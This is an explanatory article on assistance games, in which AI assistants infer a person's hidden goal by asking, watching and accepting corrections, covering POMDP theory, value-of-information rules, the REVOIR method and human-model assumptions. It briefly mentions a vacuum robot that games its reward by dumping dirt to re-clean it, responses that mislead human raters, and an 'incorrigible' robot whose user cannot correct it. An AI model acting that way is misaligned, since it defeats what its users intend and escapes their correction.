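# AI agents that learn a person's goal by interacting with them while helping

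## Helping someone whose goal is not known in advance

Some AI assistants start helping a person without full information about the person's goal. They learn it as they help, by asking questions, watching what the person does and accepting corrections. Examples include household robots, programs that play alongside a person in a game, and chatbots built on language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text).

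For example, a robot unloading a dishwasher may already be able to grip plates and open drawers, but every household stores its things differently, so it can't know in advance where this family keeps the forks. The owner could do the whole job once while the robot records it. But Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) observe in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* that pointing at the correct drawer may be enough, depending on what the robot has already learned. Pointing takes a second, and the owner does it when the robot needs to know where the forks go.

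Woodward and colleagues call the robot the assistant and the one who knows the task the principal. The principal can be a person or a second program that receives the goal and plays the person's part during training. When the assistant is a language model, the principal is usually called the user. The hidden goal, written θ (theta), is what the principal wants, and the assistant can only infer it. The assistant's belief is the probability it currently assigns to each possible goal. Its interaction policy is the rule that maps everything it has seen so far to its next move, which can be to ask, watch, act or wait.

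Writing the goal as θ assumes that the person already has a definite goal, which is often a simplification. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), which presents a training method for language models, starts from the observation that people often start a task without a fully formed goal and discover what they want by acting. Most work on hidden goals nevertheless treats θ as settled from the start.

### The assistance game

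The standard mathematical description of the situation is the assistance game, in which two players share one payoff but only one of them knows what it depends on. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it by these parts:

- a set of states $S$, the possible arrangements of the world, such as which dishes are still in the machine;
- two sets of actions, $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the assistant (R for robot);
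- a set $\Theta$ of possible goal parameters, where θ can be any information that fixes the goal: a drawer for every item or, for a coding assistant, the tests that the finished program must pass;
- a distribution $p(s_1, \theta)$ from which the first state and the goal come;
- a transition rule $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t)$, which gives the chances of each next state after both players have acted;
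- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, one number per step that counts for both players;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The human's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ gives the probability of each human action, given the state and the goal. The assistant's policy cannot depend on θ, so it has the form $\pi_R(a^R \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history of all states and actions so far. The assistant needs this history because the evidence about θ lies in how the current state came about. For example, two kitchens with half-empty dishwashers may look the same, but in one of them the owner has just taken a fork back out of the drawer where the robot put it, which suggests that the fork belongs elsewhere.

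Let $r_t$ stand for the shared reward at step $t$. Laidlaw and colleagues measure a pair of policies by its joint expected return:

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right]$$

$J$ is the total discounted shared reward over the $T$ steps of a task, averaged over the possible goals and starting states. An assistant policy that maximizes $J$ for a given human policy is a best response. The formula gives the assistant no separate reward for asking questions or guessing θ correctly. A question is worth asking only if the answer raises the return by more than asking lowers it, which is the idea behind the value of information.

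### Why a fixed partner gives a POMDP

A game in which both players can choose their policies is hard to solve because each player's best policy depends on the other's. If the principal's policy $\pi_H$ is fixed, the principal responds to every situation with known probabilities, so the assistant can treat the principal as part of the environment. The game then becomes a decision problem for one agent, whose state is the pair $(s, \theta)$. The assistant sees $s$ but not $\theta$, and the principal's actions give it information about $\theta$.

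Problems of this kind are partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of choosing actions over time in which the next state depends only on the present state and action; "partially observable" means that the agent cannot observe some of the state. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the equivalence to a 2020 paper by Shah and others. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) describe such a problem as a collection of ordinary MDPs, one for each possible goal, with the assistant placed in one of them and not told which. Conversation also fits this framework. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) treat the user as the transition rule of a chat, since the user's reply determines what the assistant faces next.

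The fixed policy also tells the assistant how to learn from what it sees. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, write the update with Bayes' rule, which in the notation above reads

$$b_t(\theta) \propto b_{t-1}(\theta)\cdot \pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)$$

The agent multiplies its belief in each goal by the probability that someone with that goal would have done what the principal just did, then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to one. Suppose the forks belong in either the left or the right drawer, and the robot starts out considering the two equally likely. An owner who wants them on the left points left 80% of the time, and an owner who wants them on the right does so 5% of the time, through carelessness. If the owner points left, the robot's belief in the left drawer rises from 50% to about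 94%. If the owner does not point left, that is also evidence, and the belief falls to about 17%.

The example also shows why the person's policy has to be fixed first. In a household where people point at the drawers they want the robot to stay out of, the same gesture would mean the opposite. How the robot's belief changes depends on the person's entire policy as well as the action they took, because the policy determines how likely that action was under each goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

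*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a second reduction to a POMDP, this time to find the best pair of policies when neither the human's nor the assistant's is fixed in advance. In this reduction, a coordinator gives each player a policy before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator's problem is a POMDP with only $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, so some best pair of policies depends on the past only through the assistant's current belief. But that pair is what the two could achieve if they could agree on everything beforehand, and the paper notes that a real system would still have to coordinate with someone it has agreed nothing with.

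Fixing the human model $\pi_H$, which describes how people act given their goal, avoids that problem. However, the solution is the best response to that model and may be a poor response to a person who acts differently. The remaining problem is also hard. Fern and Tadepalli proved that choosing the assistant's actions optimally is PSPACE-complete, even when the world itself behaves predictably. Computer scientists expect such problems to have no fast general algorithm. Fern and Tadepalli add that the hard cases in their proof are unusual ones, in which the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. A person who gives earlier clues, such as pointing at drawers, is much easier to assist.

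### Two kinds of learning

Most of these assistants are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. They learn in two ways. Training changes the weights in small steps, called gradient updates, over thousands or millions of practice tasks, each with its own goal. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the assistant still learns within each task by using its growing record of what it has seen to fit its behaviour to the goal of the person it is helping. Researchers call this combination meta-learning, or learning to learn.

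*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes how a recurrent network can adapt during a task without changing its weights. The network carries an internal state from one step to the next. This state resets at the start of each task and then changes with each observation. Woodward and colleagues train their assistant this way and withhold both the reward and the weight updates until the task is over. The assistant therefore has to learn the principal's goal from the principal rather than from its reward, and training favours weights that make it good at this.

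Nobody programs a belief into such a network, but Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, propose that its changing activity serves as one. They report several small experiments consistent with this proposal. Other designs make the belief explicit. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model write a handful of candidate goals in plain words and score each by how well it fits the conversation so far. Their method involves no training, so it learns about the user only during the task.

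Woodward and colleagues acknowledge that, during a task, their assistant can learn only from the kinds of behaviour that arose while it trained. If its training partner never pointed at anything, the assistant will not learn from a person's pointing.

### Settling the goal beforehand

The more familiar ways of training a machine fix the goal before the task begins. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Someone has to specify the reward first, and it is easy to specify the wrong one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best strategy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again. Woodward and colleagues consider it impractical to ask untrained owners to keep rewriting the reward until the robot does what they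 want.

The main alternative is to learn from demonstrations. The robot either copies them or uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what reward the person was pursuing. Demonstrations take effort, and the person has to give them when it is least clear what the robot will need to see. An efficient demonstration can also teach the robot too little. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person who makes coffee quickly in front of a robot never shows it where the spare coffee is or what to do when the pot has stood on the heat too long.

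Chatbots are commonly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score the chatbot's responses, a second model is trained to predict their judgments, and the chatbot is then trained to produce responses that this model scores highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this discourages clarifying questions, because raters judge one response at a time and a question looks less useful than an answer. They also argue that a response can mislead a rater, whereas the reward in an assistance game depends on the true goal. Both arguments are about incentives, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an assistant on ratings for comparison. The first argument applies more to rating single responses than to using ratings at all. Suh and colleagues reward whole conversations, using scores from language models that are given the user's goal when the assistant is not.

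### From hidden-goal models to language models

In 2007 Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, described the assistant's problem as a POMDP whose hidden state is the person's goal. Fern and Tadepalli later studied it as a hidden-goal MDP, with the example of a doorman who opens doors for someone whose destination is unknown. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in a journal article with the same title as the 2007 paper, tested such assistants with human subjects in two simple computer games. In all three papers the person is part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player, who may choose to teach, and called the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Laidlaw and colleagues now call both models assistance games. In 2019 Woodward and colleagues trained the two players together as neural networks, on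 tasks with two possible goals. The Minecraft building game of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than $10^{400}$. Work on language models has since taken up the same problem. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) sets cooperative inverse reinforcement learning beside CollabLLM, a method that uses rewards over several turns to train a chatbot to draw out what the user intends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues restate the game with messages as actions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) deletes details from a full description of an image and rewards the assistant for how much it recovers by questioning simulated users, some of whom run out of patience. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a human and an assistant who play the game repeatedly.

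### Four tests of generalisation

An assistant that does well in training may have learned to help only one particular partner rather than people in general. Studies check for this in four ways, listed in the table from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What is new to the assistant | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New goals, same partner | The goal only | Whether the pair relies on private habits |
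| New artificial partners | A program that it did not train with | Whether people act like any of the programs |
| New user simulators | A different language model in the role of the user | Whether people write and react like the simulator |
| New people | A person who took no part in training | Whether other people and other tasks would give the same result |

Woodward and colleagues scored each trained pair on 100 tasks that had not come up in training, but the two agents in each pair had trained together. Agents that train together can co-adapt by settling on a convention, an arbitrary signal that works only with a partner who shares it. In one experiment, the agents tended to take their first step in the same direction every time, but that direction differed between training runs, which made assistants and principals from different runs a poorer match. Testing a pair on new goals does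 not reveal this co-adaptation, because the two agents still share the convention.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each of their assistants with human models that it had not trained with. The weakness of such a test is that the models may share a fault. Two of the eight models in that study, for example, built houses much faster than the human subjects did.

User simulators, language models that play the user in a conversation, rank higher because developers can fit them to messages that real people wrote. Suh and colleagues reserved one simulator for testing and fitted it to conversations from a different period, and with different chatbots, than those used to fit the training simulator. The ranking is loose, because a language model that is only instructed to act like a user may well be further from real people than a game-playing partner fitted to human moves.

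Trials with new people directly measure how well an agent helps, but only for the participants and tasks they include. Woodward and colleagues had ten participants play a fruit-collecting game, and Suh and colleagues had 283 talk to chatbots. In the second study, assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse when tested with a simulator fitted to human messages. The one assistant from this group that was then tested with people did no better than the original model without that training, so the cheaper simulator test had revealed the same problem as the human trial.

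## Theory: when a question is worth its cost

To work out whether a question is worth asking, an assistant needs a belief about the person's goal, a value for each outcome and a prediction of how the person will reply.

Suppose a person who is cooking tells a kitchen robot to bring the fruit, and the pantry holds both lemons and plums. From what it has seen so far, the robot gives lemons a probability of 0.7 and plums 0.3. The right fruit earns 1 and the wrong fruit loses 1. If the robot acts now, it should bring lemons, and on average it earns

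$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

If the robot asks first and the person answers truthfully, it always brings the right fruit and earns 1 minus the cost of the question. The answer is therefore worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the robot should ask if the question costs less than that. The cost represents the person's time and patience, in the same units as the reward.

For the general rule, let $U(a, \theta)$ be the payoff of action $a$ when the goal is $\theta$, and let $b_m$ be the assistant's belief after it hears the reply $m$. The value of acting on a belief $b$ is the average payoff of the best action:

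$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(a, \theta)$$

The assistant should ask if

$$\mathbb{E}_m\left[V(b_m)\right] - V(b) > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of the question and the average runs over the replies that the assistant expects. The left-hand side is the value of information, an idea that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues trace to work on decision theory in the 1960s.

Leaving aside the cost of asking, this gain is never negative, because the robot can always ignore the reply and bring lemons, which still earns 0.4 on average. It does better only when some reply makes it switch to plums. This holds if the robot updates its belief correctly and asking leaves its other options open.

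People also give wrong answers, perhaps because they misheard the question. If the person's answer is right only 80% of the time, the robot faces two cases:

| Reply | How often | Belief in lemons afterwards | Best action | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lemons" | 62% | 0.90 | Bring lemons | 0.81 |
| "Plums" | 38% | 0.37 | Bring plums | 0.26 |

The average payoff, weighted by how often each reply comes, is 0.6. The question now adds only 0.2 to the 0.4 the robot could expect without asking, so it is worth asking only if it costs no more than 0.2. At 70% reliability the question is worth nothing, because the reply "plums" leaves the robot at even odds, which gives it no reason to change its plan.

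### Corrections in place of questions

So far a mistake has been final. Suppose instead that the person can send the robot back for the other fruit, at a net cost of 0.5. A wrong first choice then ends with a payoff of 0.5 instead of −1, and acting first is worth

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$$

A truthful question that costs 0.2 leaves only 0.8, so the robot should bring the lemons and wait to see whether the person objects. A correction costs more than the question, but it is needed only 30% of the time, while the question has a cost every time. With these numbers, asking is better only if the question costs less than 0.15.

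The advantage of acting first depends on the person noticing the robot's mistakes. If they miss half of them, acting first is worth about 0.63 and asking is better again. An assistant that deletes files or serves food to someone with an allergy can't rely on corrections at all.

### Three rules for asking

The simplest rule is to ask until the assistant is confident enough, which can give the right result in the fruit example. If the person answers truthfully and makes no corrections, the question is worth 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of the likelier fruit. If the penalty for asking is 0.2, the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.9.

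But 0.9 is the right threshold only for those payoffs. If the wrong fruit could make a guest ill, and choosing it loses 9 instead of 1, a robot that is 95% sure the person wants lemons earns only 0.5 on average by acting without asking. A truthful answer would add another 0.5, but a robot with a threshold of 0.9 wouldn't ask. In a recipe where either fruit would do, the same robot would ask a pointless question whenever it was less than 90% sure.

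Another rule is to ask the question that will reduce uncertainty the most. Its usual measure is entropy:

$$H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta) \log_2 b(\theta)$$

Entropy is zero when the assistant is certain of the goal and rises as its belief spreads over more goals. A question's expected information gain is the amount by which the reply is expected to reduce entropy. If the assistant gives two goals probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is 0.88 bits, so a truthful answer to "Lemons or plums?" removes 0.88 bits.

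Suppose the robot also doesn't know which of four guests the fruit is for. All four are equally likely, and the choice of guest is independent of the choice of fruit. A truthful answer to "Who is it for?" removes two bits of uncertainty, more than twice as much as an answer about the fruit. But the robot will bring lemons to the cook whichever guest the cook names, so the answer has no value. A robot that maximizes information gain asks about the guest first, while one that uses the value of information asks about the fruit.

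Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. The two agree if the assistant's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true goal, questions cost nothing and acting reveals nothing about the goal. Maximizing information gain therefore makes sense if the task is to know the goal, but an assistant usually needs to know only enough about it to choose well.

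### One policy that learns and acts

In a longer task, the assistant also has to decide when to ask and what to do in the meantime. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and others, 2020) argues that a single policy should do both the learning and the acting. In reward learning, by contrast, a system estimates the reward from human feedback and a separate procedure then acts on the estimate. In the paper's main example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy, without knowing which filling they want. Because its policy takes into account that it can learn the answer later, the robot can make the dough, which every pie needs, and leave the filling open. It can also limit its questions to preferences that matter for the task, and learn from what the person does as well as what they say. The paper demonstrates these behaviours only in simple simulated environments.

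The fruit example shows how separating learning from acting can lower the reward. Suppose the cook is on the phone, so asking a question now lowers the reward by 0.7, but asking after the call lowers it by only 0.1. A robot that must finish learning before it acts can interrupt and earn 0.3, or guess and earn 0.4. A robot that can act while it is still learning walks to the pantry, asks when the call ends and earns 0.9, minus any penalty for waiting.

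An entry on Arbital, an online reference site that covers AI alignment, warns of a related fault in algorithms that infer a reward function from a person's behaviour and then take the action that maximizes it. The fault can appear when the algorithm alternates between learning and acting. For example, a robot that concludes that the goal is lemons, and then plans as if that were certain, sees only the cost of a question and never asks. To see the benefit of asking, it has to account for its uncertainty when it plans and predict how an answer would change its belief.

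Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly concluded in 2016 that in the best solutions to their game, the robot actively learns and the human actively teaches. Laidlaw and colleagues also say that an advantage of assistance games is that they account for both interaction and uncertainty about the goal.

Sometimes the assistant can help without settling the question. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, studied robots that a person steers while the robot helps. The usual method predicted the person's goal first and then assisted with it. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, point out that a confident prediction may come only when the person has almost reached the goal, which leaves little to help with. Their robot instead picks the action with the lowest expected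 cost over all the goals:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_\theta(s, a)$$

Here $Q_\theta(s, a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ now and then finishing the task as well as possible for someone with goal $\theta$. A robot that doesn't know which of two fruits to fetch can start walking to the pantry, because that step is right whichever fruit the person wants.

The formula is an approximation that assumes the goal will become known after the next step, so a robot that uses it never asks a question that has a cost. This is reasonable when the person's steering reveals the goal anyway. In the 2015 user study, people finished faster and with less input when the robot used the formula than when it predicted the goal and blended its motion with theirs. Their ratings were mixed, though, because some disliked giving up control. The robot would account for that loss only if the formula's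 cost included it.

A question is also less valuable when one action serves several possible goals. If the robot can bring both fruits, and the only drawback is a cluttered counter that reduces the reward by 0.1, it gets a reward of 0.9 without knowing the goal. A truthful answer would then add only 0.1.

### Looking more than one question ahead

The calculations above stop after one reply, which can make a useful question look worthless. When the person's answers are right 70% of the time, one answer is worth nothing because it never gives the robot a reason to switch. But if the first answer is "plums", the robot's belief becomes even, and a second, independent answer would raise the average payoff from 0 to 0.4. The first answer is "plums" 42% of the time, so the option of asking twice is worth about 0.17. If each question lowers the payoff by 0.05, a robot that looks only one question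 ahead never asks, although it would gain by asking.

Fern and Tadepalli proved that the hidden-goal problem, which requires planning over every possible sequence of questions and actions, is PSPACE-complete. Their proof turns a logical formula into an assistance problem. Each possible goal is one clause of the formula, the assistant and the person take turns setting the formula's variables, and the reward comes only at the end. An assistant that could always find the best policy could also decide whether such formulas are true, a standard hard problem.

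Fern and Tadepalli then studied a less intrusive assistant, which offers one action at each step, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder to save a file in. The person accepts any offer that suits their goal and ignores the rest without penalty. They proposed a short-sighted rule for choosing what to offer. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by how likely each goal was at the start.

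They prove that the expected number of rejected offers is at most the entropy of the initial belief, however long the task. When the person rejects an offer and does something else, the assistant can rule out every goal that the offer suited. The remaining goals can't have been more probable in total, or the assistant would have offered the other action. Each rejection therefore removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the true goal had a starting probability of 1/1,024, the person can reject at most ten offers. An assistant that doesn't know which of 1,024 goals is most likely can stay within that limit by treating them as equally probable.

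Fern and Tadepalli also show that in some problems every assistant averages at least half as many rejections as there are bits of entropy, so no assistant can guarantee much better results than the short-sighted rule. The rule is optimal if the person has only one acceptable action in each situation for each goal. Otherwise, finding the exact optimum can be PSPACE-complete, even though wrong offers carry no penalty.

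The guarantee suits autocomplete better than the robot in the pantry. It requires a person who recognises good help and can ignore bad help without any loss, and it doesn't cover questions that take up the person's time. For a pair that plays repeatedly, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead compare the pair's total reward with that of the best joint policies in hindsight, in which both players' actions can depend on the hidden information.

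### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the one-question calculation to language models. They call their training-free method REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning). When a user asks an ambiguous factual question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes five possible meanings of the request. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR rescales the scores into weights that add up to one.
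2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each meaning. The weighted average, minus the cost of the message, is the value of answering now.
3. The model writes five candidate questions. For each one it plays the user five times, once for each meaning, and writes the reply that such a user would give.
4. After each simulated reply, REVOIR updates the weights, and the model drafts and scores a new answer. The weighted average of these scores, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
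5. If the best question has a higher value than answering now, REVOIR asks it, waits for the real reply and starts again. Otherwise it answers.

The costs depend on how many words the user is willing to read and write. In the main tests, a message has no cost if it stays within a limit of 100 words for the assistant or 50 for the user. Beyond that the cost rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit.

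In the paper's formulas, "value of information" means the whole expected value after the reply, although in the abstract it means an improvement. A truthful answer in the fruit example therefore has a value of information of 1, rather than the 0.6 given by the usual definition. The decision is the same because REVOIR compares the whole value with the value of acting.

If the user can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of answering now. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the largest weight. In the fruit example, that chance would be 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The first answer earns 1 if it is right and nothing if the user rejects it, so it contributes 0.7 on average. A correction that leads to the right fruit earns 1 minus a penalty of 0.5, so it adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the total is again 0.85.

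### Tests on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. A language model that knew the intended meaning played the user, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. ReAct is a common prompting method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The entropy threshold and information gain methods use the same weighted meanings as REVOIR but different rules for asking.

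| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Score | Questions plus corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Information gain, best setting | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR, lowest word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, best setting | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.6 | 0.569 |

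The differences in score are small. The same model scored only 0.619 even when it was shown the correct answer and asked to rephrase it. If the answer is final, REVOIR does about as well as ReAct for the same number of questions. A version of ReAct that takes a vote among 20 samples scored 0.564, slightly higher than REVOIR, but generated and processed more than three times as much text.

REVOIR's advantage is clearer when the user can make corrections, because it then gets similar scores with much less user effort. At the highest word limit, it went from 5.6 questions to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections. Its total fell at every word limit except the lowest, while the other methods that ask questions needed more questions and corrections in total. The entropy threshold, for example, requires a fixed level of certainty regardless of how easily the user could correct a mistake.

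Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before responding. With ReAct, the model asked very few questions when reasoning effort was set above "low", and its answers did not steadily improve. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers think the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of considering whether they need to ask. That fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. All three models are small, so the largest current ones may behave differently.

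When Gemini reasoned more and answered without asking anything, it scored higher than every method that asked questions, including REVOIR. Asked about Santa, it listed the actors from five versions of the story, which is like bringing both lemons and plums. None of the rules for asking had allowed for this kind of answer. The scoring didn't penalise length, so the model lost no points by covering every meaning, though a user who wanted one name might have preferred to be asked a short question.

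### Tests on household preferences

The other test, ADAPT, is a text simulation of a kitchen with more than 230 objects. The assistant prepares breakfast for a simulated person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. Every method in the table used Llama-3.1-70B, and all figures except REVOIR's come from the benchmark's original paper.

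| Method | Satisfied, familiar profiles | Satisfied, new profiles | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 44.1% | 42.9% | About 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | About 22 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | About 2 |
| Model that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a policy fine-tuned to ask them, which satisfied about 44%. For familiar profiles, the examples in REVOIR's prompt included the preferences of the person it was helping, so the result for new profiles better indicates how it would do with a stranger.

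The rule for asking accounts for only part of the gain, because it helps little when the agent's estimates of the user's preferences are poor. REVOIR did best when it kept a separate probability for each preference, such as non-dairy milk. Without example profiles, it satisfied 49–52% of preferences this way, compared with 33–36% when it weighed complete sets of preferences, which was about the same as ReAct.

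REVOIR also asked all its questions before it started cooking, because its one-step calculation doesn't handle a mix of questions and physical actions well. It therefore couldn't begin work and ask later, which is the main benefit Shah and others claim for a single policy. The methods it outperformed could mix questions and actions. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so REVOIR normally stopped asking when it estimated that another answer would add almost nothing. The model given the preferences still did about nine points better on new profiles. Some of that gap may come from questions that are useful only in combination, which REVOIR would undervalue as the robot that never asks twice does.

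### The part that people played

No one used REVOIR in a live conversation in either test. To check the simulated user and the scoring, nine annotators from a university read finished conversations about the ambiguous questions. They agreed with the simulated user on whether the last answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. When they preferred one of two answers, the automatic score favoured the same one in 41 of 57 cases.

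Agreement was weaker on rejected answers. The simulated user rejected 18 of the 89, but the annotators would have rejected only 8 of those 18. Real users might therefore make fewer corrections than the simulated one, which would make acting first less burdensome. But they might also make fewer because they overlook mistakes, which would make acting first riskier. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a simulated user who dismissed a fifth of the requests for clarification, and REVOIR still performed well, but they name trials with real users as an important next step.

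## Theory: what the assistant assumes about the person

An assistant's belief about the goal is only as accurate as its model of the person. It uses that belief to decide whether to ask a question, so an error in the model can also stop it from asking the question that would have exposed the error.

Suppose a cook wants lemons but picks up a plum by mistake while two robots watch. Both robots start out thinking the cook is equally likely to want lemons or plums. The payoffs are still 1 and −1, asking a question lowers the payoff by 0.2, and the cook answers truthfully. The robots differ only in how often they assume that people pick up the fruit they want.

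| | Trusting robot | Cautious robot |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes people pick correctly | 95% of the time | 70% of the time |
| Belief in plums afterwards | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Expected payoff from bringing plums | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Expected payoff from asking | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Decision | Bring plums | Ask |
| Actual payoff | −1 | 0.8 |

Which assumption is better depends on how often cooks pick correctly, and one mistake isn't enough to tell. If they pick correctly 95% of the time, the trusting robot averages 0.9 and the cautious one 0.8. If they pick correctly only 70% of the time, the trusting robot averages 0.4 and the cautious one still averages 0.8. With these payoffs, trusting people too much loses 0.4 on average, four times the 0.1 lost by trusting them too little.

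Watching for longer doesn't always help. If the cook chooses a second plum, the trusting robot's belief rises to 99.7%, because its model treats the two choices as independent. But if the cook has mixed up the two crates, the second choice repeats the first mistake.

Most of the work on assistance uses a human model called noisy or Boltzmann rationality:

$$\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_\theta(s, a)\big)$$

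Here $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ to someone with goal θ, and β sets how reliably people choose the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random. In the fruit example, 95% reliability corresponds to a β of about 1.5 and 70% to about 0.4. The designer can also leave the robot uncertain about β. If it considers these two values equally likely, it reaches a belief of 0.825 after one plum, expects 0.65 from acting, and asks.

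### People who teach

The formula describes someone who acts as if nobody were learning from them. A person who knows that a robot is learning from them may choose an action partly to show the robot their goal. Researchers call this behaviour pedagogic. They call a robot pragmatic if it expects such behaviour, and literal if it doesn't.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* illustrates the difference with a person and a robot who take turns building a shape from four blocks. The first two blocks already form a stack. If the person wants a wide shape, both remaining blocks belong at the side. If they want a tall shape, one belongs at the side and one on top, in either order. Each block scores 1 if it is placed correctly and -1 if it is misplaced.

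The literal robot reasons that someone who wants the wide shape always starts at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape starts there half of the time. If its initial belief in the wide shape is $b$, seeing a block at the side raises that belief to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b$ = 0.2, the belief rises only to 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot rules out the wide shape, adds a block at the side and completes the tall shape again. Whenever the robot's initial belief in the tall shape is above 2/3, no move by the person can lead to the wide one. The paper calls this robot incorrigible, meaning the person can't correct it.

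The pragmatic robot assumes that the person has thought about how a literal robot would respond. Someone who wants the tall shape could start with a block on top or at the side, but they should start on top because a block at the side might lead the literal robot to add another one there. The pragmatic robot therefore concludes that a person who places a block at the side wants the wide shape, and acts on this however strongly it favoured the tall shape before.

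This reasoning works only if the imagined literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it never made mistakes, it would complete the tall shape after either move from a starting belief of 0.2, and the person would have no reason to prefer one move over the other. The more reliable the imagined robot is, the smaller the difference between the two moves, and the more precisely the person has to respond to that difference.

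The paper proves that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible result in "action-separable" games. In these games, each goal has its own signalling moves, and the person loses nothing by using them. The calculation is also fast, with a running time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. The paper tests the method only on the block task, without human builders.

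Some alignment researchers have objected that a pragmatic robot is more sensitive to errors in its human model, because the person may not be teaching at all. The paper's scoring makes it possible to check this. Suppose people want the wide shape 20% of the time and the robot knows that. The average scores, out of a possible 2, are:

| | Person builds as if alone | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
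| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot does worse with a person who builds as if alone, because half of the people who want the tall shape start at the side and get the wide one. The paper argues that a pragmatic robot still gives the person more control over the outcome, whatever they intended. That control helps people who learn how the robot interprets their moves, but a first-time user may not know this.

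### Instructions and actions together

People also teach with words, and they tend to leave out what the context makes clear. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant that assumes the person has a plan for both of them and mentions only a few steps of it. If someone puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, the assistant should bring three of each.

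The assistant works out a joint plan for each possible goal. It checks how well each plan explains the person's actions, and uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with that plan would be to use the person's words. It infers β along with the goal instead of fixing it. The table gives the average probability the assistant assigned to the true goal in a puzzle game with keys and doors and in a simulated household.

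| Evidence used | Puzzle game | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
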